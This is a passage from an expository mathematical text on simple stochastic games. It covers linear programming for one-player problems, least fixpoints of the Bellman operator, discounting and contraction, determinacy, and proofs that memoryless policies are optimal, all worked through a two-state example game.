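When Max's policy is fixed, the natural step is to turn everything round: maximise the sum of the $v(s)$, subject to

$$v(s)\le R_\alpha(s)+\sum_{s'}T_\alpha(s,s')\,v(s')$$

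for every state and action. For discounted problems in which the player minimises costs, this is correct. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013) credits the linear programming approach to a 1963 paper by D'Epenoux. Discounted problems have only one solution to their value equations, so a program that looks for the largest solution finds the right one.

Without discounting, this naive program can give the wrong answer. Suppose Max has fixed "pass". The inequalities are

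$$v(a)\le v(b),\qquad v(b)\le v(a),\qquad v(b)\le 1+\tfrac12 v(a).$$

The first two make the numbers equal, and the third limits them to at most 2. The program returns (2, 2). But Min can play "back" forever, so the true values are (0, 0).

The error arises because the value is the least solution, while the program finds the largest. In the program for Max, minimising both made each value equal to the larger offer and selected the least solution. We cannot minimise for Min, because we would then need $v(b)$ to be at least the smaller of two offers, meaning at least one offer *or* at least the other. A linear program cannot express this choice, since all its inequalities must hold together.

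The remedy is to find the set $Z$ of states from which Min can avoid all reward for ever, and to set their values to 0 before solving the program. Finding $Z$ takes only a search of the graph:

1. Start with all the states.
2. Remove each state where every available action either has a positive reward or may lead to a state already removed.
3. Repeat the second step until no more states drop out. The states left over form $Z$.

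Final states have no actions and always stay in $Z$. With Max fixed to "pass", $a$ and $b$ also stay, because "pass" leads from $a$ to $b$ and "back" leads from $b$ to $a$, both with reward 0. Both states therefore have value 0. With Max fixed to "stop", $a$ is removed first because "stop" has reward 1. Then $b$ is removed because "back" leads to $a$ and "toss" has a positive reward. We need the program only in this second case. Its inequalities are $v(a)\le1$, $v(b)\le v(a)$ and $v(b)\le1+\tfrac12v(a)$, and it returns $v(a)=v(b)=1$.

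In full, the corrected program for finite values is

$$\begin{aligned}\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_s v(s)\\ \text{subject to}\quad & v(s)=0\quad\text{for } s\in Z,\\ & v(s)\le R_\alpha(s)+\sum_{s'}T_\alpha(s,s')\,v(s')\quad\text{for } s\notin Z \text{ and } \alpha\in A(s).\end{aligned}$$

This is enough because the true values are the maximum among vectors that satisfy the inequalities. Under an optimal policy for Min, the token cannot stay outside $Z$ forever with positive probability. Otherwise it would end up in a recurrent class outside $Z$. Such a class would either pay rewards infinitely often, making the total infinite, or pay nothing, in which case its states would belong to $Z$. So with probability 1, play either ends or reaches $Z$, where the values are fixed at 0. Repeatedly substituting the inequalities for this policy into themselves therefore leaves a remainder that shrinks to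 0, so no vector that satisfies them can exceed the true values, which also satisfy them.

Chatterjee and colleagues face the same problem when they certify lower bounds. Satisfying the naive inequalities does not prove that a vector is a lower bound, as (2, 2) shows, so their certificate also includes a set of states to treat as zero. This set must contain every state of $Z$, but it may contain others, because extra zeros only weaken the bound. The certificate shows that a state is outside $Z$ by giving it a finite rank, which counts steps towards a positive reward. If the state has no reward itself, every action there must have some chance of leading to a lower rank, so Min cannot be sure of avoiding reward. The order in which states drop out of the search above provides the same evidence.

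### How much work one player's problem takes

Both programs have one variable per state and roughly one inequality per action. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time and the graph searches are also fast, so a computer can find an optimal policy for a one-player problem in polynomial time. Recovering Max's policy from the values takes some care, because two actions can look equally good when only one of them ever collects the reward. Against "back", for example, both of Max's actions appear to be worth 1, but Max gets nothing by always passing.

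Other methods, such as value iteration and policy iteration, are more common in practice, although Hartmanns and colleagues note that these two can take exponential time in the worst case without discounting. None of these methods is needed if the token can never return to a vertex it has left. *Finding Optimal Strategies of Almost Acyclic Simple Stochatic Games* (2014) observes that one can then compute the values backwards from the sinks in linear time, even with two players.

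When each player owns 20 two-action states, we can find what one of Max's policies guarantees by solving a single linear program instead of about a million Markov chains, one for each of Min's policies. Finding Max's best policy by trying them all would still take about a million linear programs. But since anyone can check a single policy's guarantee quickly, a policy is useful as evidence about the game's value.

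### Why a best response is not enough

Solving an MDP gives the best response to one policy, and that response may do badly against other policies. Max's best response to "toss" is "pass", which earns 2 from either state. If Min switches to "back", "pass" earns nothing, although "stop" would have guaranteed 1.

The players could keep replying to each other. If Min starts with "toss", Max replies with "pass", Min with "back" and Max with "stop". Min's best response to "stop" is again "back", so they have reached the saddle point. The results for one player do not guarantee that such an exchange reaches a saddle point in every game. Strategy iteration, which Křetínský and colleagues describe, also solves an MDP in each round, but it uses the result to improve the policy it had fixed.

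Even a best response to an optimal policy need not be optimal. Suppose "toss" gives only half a point. Against "toss", Max now gets 1 from either state with either policy, because the value of "pass" satisfies $v=\tfrac12+\tfrac12v$, and "stop" gives 1 at $a$ and $\tfrac12+\tfrac12=1$ at $b$. Since "stop" still guarantees 1, "toss" is now optimal for Min. "Pass" is a best response to it, but if Max commits to "pass", Min can still reply with "back" and leave Max with nothing.

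## The Bellman equation and its least solution

We can find the values of a game by solving a system of equations, one per state, that accounts for both players' choices. This avoids trying policies one at a time, which takes far too long in a large game. The equations can have infinitely many solutions, and the smallest one gives the values.

Let $v$ assign a non-negative number $v(s)$ to every state, and suppose that Max can expect $v(s')$ more points once the token reaches $s'$. An action at $s$ is then worth its reward plus the average of these numbers over the possible next states. The Bellman operator $f$ looks one move ahead in this way and gives each state the worth of its owner's best action:

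$$f(v)(s)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s \text{ is a final state,}\\[2pt] \max_{\alpha\in A(s)}\big(R_\alpha(s)+\sum_{s'}T_\alpha(s,s')\,v(s')\big) & \text{if Max chooses at } s,\\[2pt] \min_{\alpha\in A(s)}\big(R_\alpha(s)+\sum_{s'}T_\alpha(s,s')\,v(s')\big) & \text{if Min chooses at } s.\end{cases}$$

An action that attains the maximum or minimum is a greedy action for $v$.

Final states need their own line because they have no actions to compare. The minimum of an empty set is usually defined as ∞, as in *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Weininger, 2023). Without the first line, a final state owned by Min would have value ∞.

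If the numbers in $v$ are the true values, looking one move further ahead should not change them. This gives the Bellman equation, $v=f(v)$. An assignment that satisfies it is a fixpoint of $f$. For the two-state game the equation reads

$$v(a)=\max\big(1,\;v(b)\big),\qquad v(b)=\min\big(v(a),\;1+\tfrac12v(a)\big).$$

### Two properties of the operator

The operator is monotone, meaning that raising entries of $v$ never lowers an entry of $f(v)$. Because the probabilities are non-negative, doing so cannot lower the worth of any action, so it cannot lower the largest or smallest worth at any state.

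It is also non-expansive, which means that it never increases the largest difference between two assignments. Write $\|v-w\|$ for that difference. The worth of an action under $v$ and under $w$ differs by at most $T_\alpha(s)\,\|v-w\|$, and $T_\alpha(s)$ is at most 1. Taking a maximum or minimum cannot increase the difference either, because

$$\big|\min_i x_i-\min_i y_i\big|\;\le\;\max_i|x_i-y_i|,$$

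and the same holds with max in place of min on the left. *Recursive Filtering and Stochastic Control under Finite Partition-Based Observations* (2026) uses this inequality in the same way for a control problem with limited observations.

Monotonicity fails if the weights can be negative. Chatterjee, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Equations with Min and Max Operators*, give the example

$$x_1=\max(x_2,x_3),\qquad x_2=1-x_3,\qquad x_3=0.5\,x_3+0.2,$$

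whose solution is (0.6, 0.6, 0.4). Raising the constant 0.2 to 0.25 raises $x_3$ to 0.5, but it lowers $x_1$ to 0.5 as well. In a simple stochastic game, a higher reward can never lower a value.

### Counting up from zero

Let $v_0=0$ at every state and let $v_{n+1}=f(v_n)$. Then $v_n(s)$ is the value of the game that starts at $s$ and stops after $n$ moves.

This is clear for $n=0$, when no moves remain and Max earns nothing. Now suppose it holds for $n$, and let $n+1$ moves remain. The owner of the current state $s$ picks an action, Max collects the reward, and a game with $n$ moves remains, worth $v_n(s')$ from the next state $s'$. The owner should therefore pick a greedy action for $v_n$, which gives $s$ the value $f(v_n)(s)$. The opponent's memory makes no difference, because each player can secure $v_n(s')$ from $s'$ however the token got there.

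Both players therefore have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state and the number of moves left. In the one-square game with a deadline, for example, the greedy action is to wait on every move before the last and cash in on the last move.

The sequence $v_0,v_1,v_2,\dots$ is non-decreasing. Rewards are non-negative, so $v_0\le v_1$, and applying the monotone operator to both sides gives $v_1\le v_2$, and so on. For each state $s$, $v_n(s)$ therefore has a limit $v^*(s)$, which is infinite if the values grow without bound.

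The limit $v^*$ is a fixpoint of $f$. If finitely many sequences rise, their sum, maximum and minimum rise to the sum, maximum and minimum of their limits. (If some limits are infinite, 0 times ∞ counts as 0, since a state that an action cannot lead to does not affect that action's value.) So $f(v_n)$ rises to $f(v^*)$. But $f(v_n)$ is $v_{n+1}$, which rises to $v^*$, so $f(v^*)=v^*$.

This step can fail in an infinite game. Suppose Min chooses a delay of any finite length, after which Max receives one point. Max always receives the point if play has no deadline. But Min can choose a delay longer than any given deadline, so $v_n$ is 0 at the starting state for every $n$.

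Every non-negative fixpoint is at least $v^*$. If $w$ is such a fixpoint, then $v_0\le w$. Applying the operator $n$ times to both sides gives $v_n\le w$, because the operator leaves $w$ unchanged. This holds for every $n$, so $v^*\le w$.

These arguments use two general theorems about complete lattices, which are ordered sets where every collection of elements has a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound. Assignments of numbers from 0 to ∞ to the states form a complete lattice when ordered state by state. Kleene's theorem shows that if a monotone operator also preserves the limits of rising sequences, iterating it from the smallest element approaches its least fixpoint. The Knaster–Tarski theorem requires only monotonicity. It guarantees that a least fixpoint exists and is the greatest lower bound of all assignments $w$ with $f(w)\le w$, but it doesn't provide an iterative procedure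 for approaching it.

The second theorem gives a quick test for upper bounds. In the two-state game, $f(3,3)=(3,\,2.5)$. Neither number has gone up, so $(3,3)$ is an upper bound on the least fixpoint. The inequalities in the linear program for Max are the same condition, $f(w)\le w$, for a game in which only Max has choices. The reverse test doesn't work for lower bounds, because an assignment that the operator does not lower can still be larger than the least fixpoint.

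### Solutions that are too large

The two-state game has infinitely many fixpoints. "Back" is at least as good for Min as "toss" when $v(a)\le1+\tfrac12v(a)$, which for finite values means $v(a)\le2$. The second equation then becomes $v(b)=v(a)$, and the first becomes $v(a)=\max(1,v(a))$, which holds for any $v(a)\ge1$. So every pair $(x,x)$ with $x$ between 1 and 2 is a fixpoint. If $v(a)$ is finite but larger than 2, Min prefers to toss, and $v(b)$ is smaller than $v(a)$ but larger than 1. The first equation would then give $v(a)=v(b)$, a contradiction. The only other solution is ∞ at both states.

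The starting point therefore matters. The table gives the numbers at $(a,b)$ after each round.

| Round | Starting from (0, 0) | Starting from (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (3, 3) |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (3, 2.5) |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (2.5, 2.5) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (2.5, 2.25) |
| 4 | (1, 1) | (2.25, 2.25) |
| Limit | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |

The first iteration reaches the true values after two rounds. The second decreases towards (2, 2), twice the true values, and Křetínský and colleagues point out that any method of lowering an overestimate step by step can get stuck above the true values in this way. From some starting points, the iteration doesn't converge at all. Starting from (1, 2), it alternates forever between (2, 1) and (1, 2).

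To see what goes wrong, suppose that the game has a deadline and that Max receives a bonus of $w(s)$ if play is at $s$ when the deadline comes. Iterating from $w$ gives the values of this game. With a bonus of 3, Max wants to keep passing until the deadline. Min replies by tossing, because a toss gives away one point but halves the chance that Max gets the bonus. Once Max's expected payoff is down to 2 points, Min gains nothing from another toss, which would leave it at $1+\tfrac12\cdot2=2$. The players can then pass the token back and forth until the deadline, however far away it is. But the original game has no deadline, so Max never gets a bonus.

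In the fixpoint (1.5, 1.5), the numbers at $a$ and $b$ are justified only by each other. The moves between them pay nothing and cannot end play, so no actual reward supports the overestimate. If "back" paid any positive amount, (2, 2) would be the only finite fixpoint. It would also be correct, since Max could collect that amount forever if Min never tossed.

A loop without rewards causes trouble only if both players are content to stay in it. Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Weininger illustrate this with the equations

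$$x(p)=\max\big(0.1,\;x(q)\big),\qquad x(q)=\min\big(0.8,\;x(p)\big).$$

Max can leave the loop at $p$ for 0.1, and Min can leave it at $q$ for 0.8. Both players would rather stay, so giving both states the same number, anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8, produces a fixpoint. If the players swap states, both want to leave, and the only fixpoint is (0.1, 0.8). Křetínský and colleagues prove that whenever a fixpoint differs from the values, the game contains a set of states like the first loop. The players can keep the token inside this set, none of its states gives a reward, and the fixpoint assigns them all the same wrong number.

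*Fixpoint Theory* (Baldan, Eggert and colleagues, 2021) gives a test for whether a fixpoint is the least one. It works for monotone, non-expansive operators on assignments of numbers with a fixed upper limit. The test starts with all states that have a positive number. If these numbers were all lowered by the same tiny amount, the operator's result might fall by less than that amount at some of the states. The test removes those states and repeats this step with the ones that are left. The fixpoint is the least one exactly when no states remain.

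At (1.5, 1.5) both states remain, because "pass" and "back" transmit the full reduction. At (1, 1), state $a$ is removed first, because "stop" still gives 1. Then $b$ is removed, because its greedy action leads to $a$, whose number no longer falls. No states remain, so (1, 1) is the least fixpoint.

The smallest solution is the right one because Max gets nothing from an endless play without rewards. If such a play counted as an infinite total instead, both states would have value 2, the largest finite solution of the same equations. Phalakarn and Hasuo (2026), in *Value Iteration for Stochastic Parity Games*, describe a similar contrast for games that Max either wins or loses. Max's chances of winning are the least solution of the Bellman equation if Max has to reach a target, and the greatest if Max has to avoid certain states forever. In parity games, where the winner depends on which numbers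 keep recurring, the chances still satisfy the Bellman equation but in general are neither its least nor its greatest solution.

### How a chance of ending leaves one solution

Suppose now that every action ends play with probability at least $\varepsilon>0$. The transition probabilities of each action then sum to at most $\lambda=1-\varepsilon$, and the argument for non-expansiveness gives the stronger bound

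$$\|f(v)-f(w)\|\;\le\;\lambda\,\|v-w\|.$$

An operator that shrinks all differences by a fixed factor $\lambda<1$ is a contraction. It cannot have two finite fixpoints, because the difference $d$ between them would satisfy $d\le\lambda d$ and so would be 0. Banach's theorem adds that a fixpoint exists and that iteration from any finite starting point $x$ converges to it. In the form that Bertrand and colleagues give, the error after $k$ rounds is at most

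$$\frac{\lambda^k}{1-\lambda}\,\|f(x)-x\|.$$

This covers all discounted games, and *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses the contraction argument for discounted problems with one player.

If we add a chance of 0.1 of ending to every move of the two-state game, the equations become

$$v(a)=\max\big(1,\;0.9\,v(b)\big),\qquad v(b)=\min\big(0.9\,v(a),\;1+0.45\,v(a)\big).$$

Their only finite solution is (1, 0.9). Passing the token round the loop once now multiplies an overestimate by 0.81, so overestimates can no longer persist. Iteration from (3, 3), which went wrong before, reaches (1, 0.9) after eleven rounds. But convergence can be slow when the chance of ending is tiny. If that chance is one in a million, Banach's bound takes about 693,000 rounds to halve.

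Stopping games also have a single finite fixpoint, even though some of their actions may have no chance of ending play. In the two-state game without "back", where $v(b)=1+\tfrac12v(a)$, one round may not shrink a difference, because raising $v(b)$ from 2 to 3 raises the next value at $a$ by 1. But two rounds always cut the largest difference at least in half, so the only finite fixpoint is (2, 2).

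Comparing bonuses explains why $f$ has at most one fixpoint in any stopping game. Suppose two versions of a stopping game with $N$ states have a deadline after $N$ moves, and their bonuses differ by at most $d$. Max receives the bonus only if play lasts until the deadline, which has probability at most $1-p_{\min}^N$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive probability in the game. The values of the two versions therefore differ by at most $(1-p_{\min}^N)\,d$. So $N$ rounds of $f$ form a contraction, although a single round may not. Baldan and colleagues call such an operator a power contraction. Every fixpoint of $f$ is also a fixpoint of $N$ rounds of $f$, and a contraction has at most one fixpoint.

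*On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025) describes another way to remove the extra solutions when a single player tries to reach or avoid a target, which is to merge the states among which the player could circle forever. If the player wants to avoid the target, these states become part of the losing sink, because circling forever avoids the target. If the player wants to reach it, each set of these states with a way out becomes a single state. The new problem has the same least fixpoint and no others.

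Uniqueness also matters when a fixpoint is used as a definition. In reinforcement learning, bisimulation metrics measure how much two states of an MDP differ in their rewards and in what can follow. They are usually defined as the unique fixpoint of a discounted operator, but without discounting there may be infinitely many fixpoints. Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, define the distance as the value of a turn-based game. Max picks an action at one of the two states, and Min answers with an action at the other and decides how to pair their random outcomes. Max receives the difference between the two rewards, and play continues from the next pair of states. The value is the smallest non-negative fixpoint, so the distance is well defined even without discounting.

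### Determinacy

The value of a game concerns what the players can guarantee with their strategies, so a fixpoint alone does not establish that a game has one. A game is determined if Max's guarantee equals Min's ceiling at every state $s$:

$$\sup_\sigma\inf_\tau u_s(\sigma,\tau)\;=\;\inf_\tau\sup_\sigma u_s(\sigma,\tau).$$

Here $u_s(\sigma,\tau)$ is again the expected total reward from $s$ under the strategies $\sigma$ and $\tau$.

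Max's guarantee can never exceed Min's ceiling, because any pair of strategies $\sigma_0$ and $\tau_0$ satisfies

$$\inf_\tau u_s(\sigma_0,\tau)\;\le\;u_s(\sigma_0,\tau_0)\;\le\;\sup_\sigma u_s(\sigma,\tau_0).$$

The left-hand side does not depend on $\tau_0$, nor the right-hand side on $\sigma_0$, so sup-inf is at most inf-sup.

The reverse inequality is harder to prove. With a deadline, both players can work backwards from the last move, and their greedy actions secure the same number, but without a deadline there is no last move to start from. Bertrand and colleagues cite a general theorem of Maitra and Sudderth, by which a stochastic game is determined if its payoff is bounded and measurable (measurability is a technical condition that makes expected payoffs well defined). The theorem covers Condon's form, where Max wins either 1 or 0, but it doesn't cover total rewards when they are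 unbounded. It also doesn't establish how much memory the players need. For simple stochastic games, the proof that memoryless policies are optimal shows both that the game is determined and that the players need no memory, because it gives each player a memoryless policy that secures the least fixpoint $v^*$ against every strategy of the opponent.

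## Why memoryless policies are enough in finite games

Let $v^*$ be the least fixpoint of the Bellman operator of a finite simple stochastic game. The theorem states that Max has a policy $\sigma^*$ and Min has a policy $\tau^*$ such that

$$u_s(\sigma,\tau^*)\;\le\;v^*(s)\;\le\;u_s(\sigma^*,\tau)$$

for every starting state $s$, every strategy $\sigma$ of Max and every strategy $\tau$ of Min. These strategies may use the whole history and may randomise. Zielonka, in *Perfect-information Stochastic Parity Games*, calls a policy that is optimal from every state "universally optimal". If $v^*(s)$ is infinite, the right-hand inequality means that $\sigma^*$ earns an infinite expected total from $s$ whatever Min does.

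The irrelevance of the past is not enough to show that a player can keep repeating a best action. In the two-state game, both of Max's actions at $a$ are worth 1. If Min always hands the token back, Max can pass a thousand times, then stop, and still collect 1. No single pass reduces what Max can still collect, but Max earns 0 by passing on every visit.

This problem can arise even without chance. Bertrand and colleagues give an example of a game with no random moves that has a target and two other vertices, all of value 1. Max can choose an action that looks optimal at every step and still never reach the target. They write that "some notion of progress is missing".

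### Min can follow any greedy policy

Min doesn't have this problem. Let $\tau^*$ pick a greedy action for $v^*$ at each of Min's states, with ties broken in any way, and let Max use any strategy $\sigma$. Write $s_n$ for the state after $n$ moves and $R_0,R_1,R_2,\dots$ for the rewards of the successive moves. Once play has ended, rewards and $v^*(s_n)$ count as 0. The claim is that for every $n$

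$$\mathbb E\big[R_0+\dots+R_{n-1}+v^*(s_n)\big]\;\le\;v^*(s).$$

The sum on the left is the points Max has collected plus the value of the token's current state. For $n=0$ the two sides are equal. For the induction step, take any history of $n$ moves that leaves the token at a state $t$.

If Max owns $t$ and picks action $\alpha$, the next reward plus the expected value of the next state is $R_\alpha(t)+\sum_{t'}T_\alpha(t,t')\,v^*(t')$, which is at most $v^*(t)$ because $v^*(t)$ is the maximum of this quantity over Max's actions. If Max randomises, the result is an average of such quantities, so it is also at most $v^*(t)$. If Min owns $t$, the greedy action gives exactly $v^*(t)$. So the sum does not grow on average with the next move, whatever the history.

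Since $v^*(s_n)$ is never negative, we can drop it from the left-hand side. The expected reward from the first $n$ moves is then at most $v^*(s)$ for every $n$, so the expected total reward is also at most $v^*(s)$. This proves the left-hand half of the theorem.

Memory does not help Max here because the bound holds after every history. In the two-state game, "back" is worth 1 at $b$ and "toss" 1.5, so Min's greedy policy is "back". Against it, the sum of Max's points and the value of the current state starts at 1 and never exceeds 1, however Max varies the moves.

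The argument uses only the inequality $f(v^*)\le v^*$, so it works for any assignment $w$ with $f(w)\le w$. Min's greedy policy for such a $w$ holds Max to at most the values in $w$, even if they are only rough upper bounds. For example, $(3,3)$ has this property, and Min's greedy action for it is "toss". Always tossing holds Max to at most 3 points, although the exact figure is 2.

### Determinacy

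We first show that the game is determined, then find a policy for Max. Recall that $v_n(s)$ is the value of the game that stops after $n$ moves, and that Max has an optimal strategy for it that depends on the current state and the number of moves left. When there is no deadline, Max can use the same strategy for the first $n$ moves and play anything afterward. Later rewards cannot be negative, so this guarantees Max an expected total of at least $v_n(s)$.

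The numbers $v_n(s)$ rise to $v^*(s)$. Max's guarantee is therefore at least $v^*(s)$:

$$\sup_\sigma\inf_\tau u_s(\sigma,\tau)\;\ge\;v^*(s)\;\ge\;\sup_\sigma u_s(\sigma,\tau^*)\;\ge\;\inf_\tau\sup_\sigma u_s(\sigma,\tau).$$

The guarantee can never exceed the ceiling, so all four quantities are equal. Every finite simple stochastic game is determined, and its value at $s$ is $v^*(s)$. Bertrand and colleagues prove determinacy in this way for games in which Max tries to reach a target. Unlike the theorem of Maitra and Sudderth, the argument also covers unbounded and infinite totals.

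These strategies are flawed because they require Max to count moves and may only come close to the value. In the one-square game, for example, only the policy of always waiting reaches 4.

### A discount gives Max a policy

Suppose we repeat Min's argument for a greedy policy of Max. The inequalities turn round, and against any strategy of Min we get

$$\mathbb E\big[R_0+\dots+R_{n-1}+v^*(s_n)\big]\;\ge\;v^*(s).$$

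This time we cannot drop $v^*(s_n)$, because it is on the larger side of the inequality. If Max always passes and Min always hands the token back, then $v^*(s_n)$ is 1 for every $n$ and the inequality holds, but every reward is 0, so Max never collects the point that each state is worth.

A discount fixes this by making distant points nearly worthless. Choose a discount factor $\gamma<1$ and multiply every transition probability by it. The Bellman operator of the discounted game is a contraction, so it has exactly one finite fixpoint, $v_\gamma$. Let $\sigma_\gamma$ be a greedy policy of Max for $v_\gamma$. The same induction gives, with the original probabilities and any strategy of Min,

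$$\mathbb E\big[R_0+\gamma R_1+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}R_{n-1}+\gamma^n v_\gamma(s_n)\big]\;\ge\;v_\gamma(s).$$

If no reward exceeds $M$, then $v_\gamma$ is at most $M/(1-\gamma)$, so the last term is at most $\gamma^nM/(1-\gamma)$ and shrinks to 0 as $n$ grows. The discounted total is therefore at least $v_\gamma(s)$. The undiscounted total is at least as large as the discounted one, because no reward is negative. Hence

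$$u_s(\sigma_\gamma,\tau)\;\ge\;v_\gamma(s)\qquad\text{for every state } s \text{ and every strategy } \tau \text{ of Min.}$$

So $\sigma_\gamma$ guarantees Max at least $v_\gamma(s)$ in the original game. Next we check that this guarantee approaches $v^*(s)$ as $\gamma$ rises to 1. It cannot exceed $v^*(s)$, because Min's policy $\tau^*$ holds Max to that amount. For a lower bound, consider only the first $n$ moves. Discounting multiplies each of their rewards by at least $\gamma^n$, so

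$$v_\gamma(s)\;\ge\;\gamma^n\,v_n(s).$$

As $\gamma$ rises to 1, the right-hand side tends to $v_n(s)$. The limit of $v_\gamma(s)$ is therefore at least $v_n(s)$ for every $n$, and so at least $v^*(s)$. If $v^*(s)$ is infinite, $v_\gamma(s)$ grows without bound.

We have a policy for each discount factor, but we need one for the original game. For each $\gamma = \tfrac12,\tfrac23,\tfrac34,\tfrac45,\dots$, pick a greedy policy $\sigma_\gamma$. Max has finitely many policies, so at least one of them, $\sigma^*$, must come up infinitely often. It guarantees $v_\gamma(s)$ for infinitely many $\gamma$ that approach 1, so it guarantees $v^*(s)$. The same $\sigma^*$ works from every starting state and against every strategy of Min, which completes the proof.

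In the two-state game, the discounted equations are

$$v(a)=\max\big(1,\;\gamma\,v(b)\big),\qquad v(b)=\min\big(\gamma\,v(a),\;1+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,v(a)\big).$$

Their solution is $(1,\gamma)$. At $a$, "stop" is worth 1 and "pass" is worth $\gamma^2$, so the discount breaks the tie. "Stop" is therefore the greedy action for every $\gamma<1$, and it is the policy selected in the proof.

We need discount factors that approach 1, because the policy for a single discount factor may be wrong. In the one-square game, waiting for as long as play lasts has a discounted total of $2/(1-\gamma/2)$. For $\gamma=0.5$ this is about 2.67, so Max should cash in for 3. For $\gamma=0.9$ it is about 3.64, so Max should wait. The two actions are equally good at $\gamma=\tfrac23$. In the sequence $\tfrac12,\tfrac23,\tfrac34,\dots$, the greedy action can therefore be "cash in" only for the first two discount factors,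 and it is "wait" for all later ones.

### Where the proof uses the assumptions

Each state has finitely many actions, so a greedy action always exists. If Max could instead choose any positive whole number $k$ at a single state and end play with a reward of $1-1/k$, the value would be 1, but no choice would attain it.

The finite number of states matters only in Max's half of the proof. Having finitely many states and actions bounds the rewards by $M$ and ensures that some policy comes up infinitely often. Min's half would also work with infinitely many states, as long as Min has a greedy action at each of them.

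The argument uses the assumption that rewards are non-negative in three places. In Min's half, it lets us drop $v^*(s_n)$. In the proof of determinacy, it lets us ignore rewards after the deadline. In Max's half, it ensures that removing the discount cannot lower the total.

The proof also relies on the players taking turns. At each state the operator takes a single maximum or minimum over actions, so one action attains it and neither player needs to randomise.

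### Why the players differ

For both players, every optimal policy is greedy for $v^*$. Every greedy policy for Min is also optimal, but a greedy policy for Max may not be. This difference comes from how the Bellman operator changes when a player fixes a policy.

Suppose Max fixes $\sigma$, and let $f_\sigma$ be the Bellman operator of the game that remains. By the result on determinacy, the least fixpoint of $f_\sigma$ is exactly what $\sigma$ guarantees. So $\sigma$ is optimal when $v^*$ is the least fixpoint of $f_\sigma$. Being greedy only makes $v^*$ *a* fixpoint of $f_\sigma$. With "pass" fixed in the two-state game, the equations become

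$$v(a)=v(b),\qquad v(b)=\min\big(v(a),\;1+\tfrac12v(a)\big),$$

and every pair $(x,x)$ with $0\le x\le2$ solves them. The pair $(1,1)$ is among these solutions, but the least is $(0,0)$. With "stop" fixed, $(1,1)$ is the only solution.

Deleting Max's actions can lower the operator $f$ and so create smaller fixpoints, whereas deleting Min's actions can only raise it. When Min fixes a policy $\tau$, any fixpoint $w$ of the resulting operator $f_\tau$ satisfies $f(w)\le f_\tau(w)=w$, so $w\ge v^*$ by the Knaster–Tarski theorem. If $\tau$ is greedy, $v^*$ is itself a fixpoint of $f_\tau$, and is therefore the least one.

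An endless game without rewards gives Max nothing, so Min never loses by delaying. If "toss" gives only half a point in the two-state game, both players face a tie between their actions. Min can choose either action and still limit Max to 1, but Max has to choose "stop".

In a stopping game the difference disappears, because once either player fixes a policy, the remaining operator has only one finite fixpoint. Bertrand and colleagues prove that in stopping games where Max tries to reach a target, a policy of either player is optimal exactly when it is greedy for the values.

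For optimal policies $\sigma^*$ and $\tau^*$, the game has the same least fixpoint before anyone fixes a policy, after either player does, and after both do. Baldan and colleagues state the theorem in this form. The theorem also yields the one-player result behind the table of four policy pairs. If one player has fixed a policy, the theorem applies to the smaller game, so the other player has a best response that is itself a policy. Gurvich and Miltersen point out that we can therefore test whether a policy is optimal by trying it against only the opponent's finitely many policies.

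### Building Max's policy from progress

Another proof shows which of several greedy actions Max should take at $v^*$, which the discounting proof does not. It does this by defining precisely what counts as progress for Max. It assumes that all values are finite, since the discounting proof already covers infinite ones.

Give ranks to the states of positive value, in rounds:

1. Rank a state of Max's if at least one greedy action there pays a positive reward or may lead to a state ranked in an earlier round.
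2. Rank a state of Min's if every greedy action there pays a positive reward or may lead to a state ranked in an earlier round.
3. Continue until a round adds no more states. The rank of a state is the number of the round that added it.

In the two-state game with $v^*=(1,1)$, $a$ gets its rank in the first round, because "stop" gives a point. $b$ gets its rank in the second round, because Min's only greedy action there, "back", leads to $a$. At each ranked state, Max's new policy takes a greedy action that gave the state its rank, which at $a$ is "stop". At states of value 0, Max can take any action.

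The construction works only if every state of positive value gets a rank. Suppose some do not, and let $Y$ be the set of them. At each of Max's states in $Y$, every greedy action yields no payoff and leads only to states in $Y$, to states of value 0, or to the end of play. At each of Min's states in $Y$, at least one greedy action does the same.

Now multiply $v^*$ by $1-\varepsilon$ on $Y$ and leave it alone elsewhere. Call the result $w$, and apply the Bellman operator to it.

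- At Max's states in $Y$, the greedy actions lose exactly the fraction $\varepsilon$ of their worth. All other actions were worth less than the maximum before, so if $\varepsilon$ is small enough they do not overtake. The new maximum is $(1-\varepsilon)\,v^*(s)$, which is $w(s)$.
- At Min's states in $Y$, at least one action is now worth $(1-\varepsilon)\,v^*(s)$, so the minimum is at most $w(s)$.
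- Outside $Y$, lowering some entries cannot raise the result, so it is at most $v^*(s)=w(s)$.

Together these give $f(w)\le w$. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, $v^*$ is the smallest assignment with this property. But $w$ is smaller than $v^*$ on $Y$, so $Y$ is empty.

At the larger fixpoint $(1.5,1.5)$, by contrast, neither state gets a rank, because the greedy actions "pass" and "back" pay nothing.

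We still have to show that the new policy, $\sigma^*$, secures $v^*$ against every strategy of Min. Once Max has fixed $\sigma^*$, only Min has choices to make. Min's half of the theorem and the determinacy result both apply to this one-player game, so Min has a best response $\tau$ that is a policy. It is therefore enough to check $\sigma^*$ against $\tau$, and fixing both policies turns the game into a Markov chain.

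If the token has a positive chance of settling in a recurrent class that contains a positive reward, Max's expected total is infinite and there is nothing more to prove. Otherwise, every class in which the token can settle has only zero rewards. Let $C$ be such a class.

No move in $C$ lowers $v^*$ on average, because Max's actions are greedy and Min's are worth at least the minimum. At a state in $C$ where $v^*$ is highest, the average over the next states is therefore at least as high, so $v^*$ must have this highest value at all of them. Since the token can get from any state of $C$ to any other, $v^*$ equals a constant $c$ throughout $C$, so Min's actions in $C$ are greedy too.

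Suppose $c$ were positive. Then every state in $C$ would have a rank. At the state with the lowest rank, the chosen action would have to give a reward or have a chance of moving the token to a state of lower rank. Neither is possible, because no action in $C$ gives a reward and the token cannot leave $C$. So $c=0$.

With probability 1, play therefore ends or settles where $v^*$ is 0, and $\mathbb E[v^*(s_n)]$ tends to 0. That removes the obstacle in the inequality for greedy policies:

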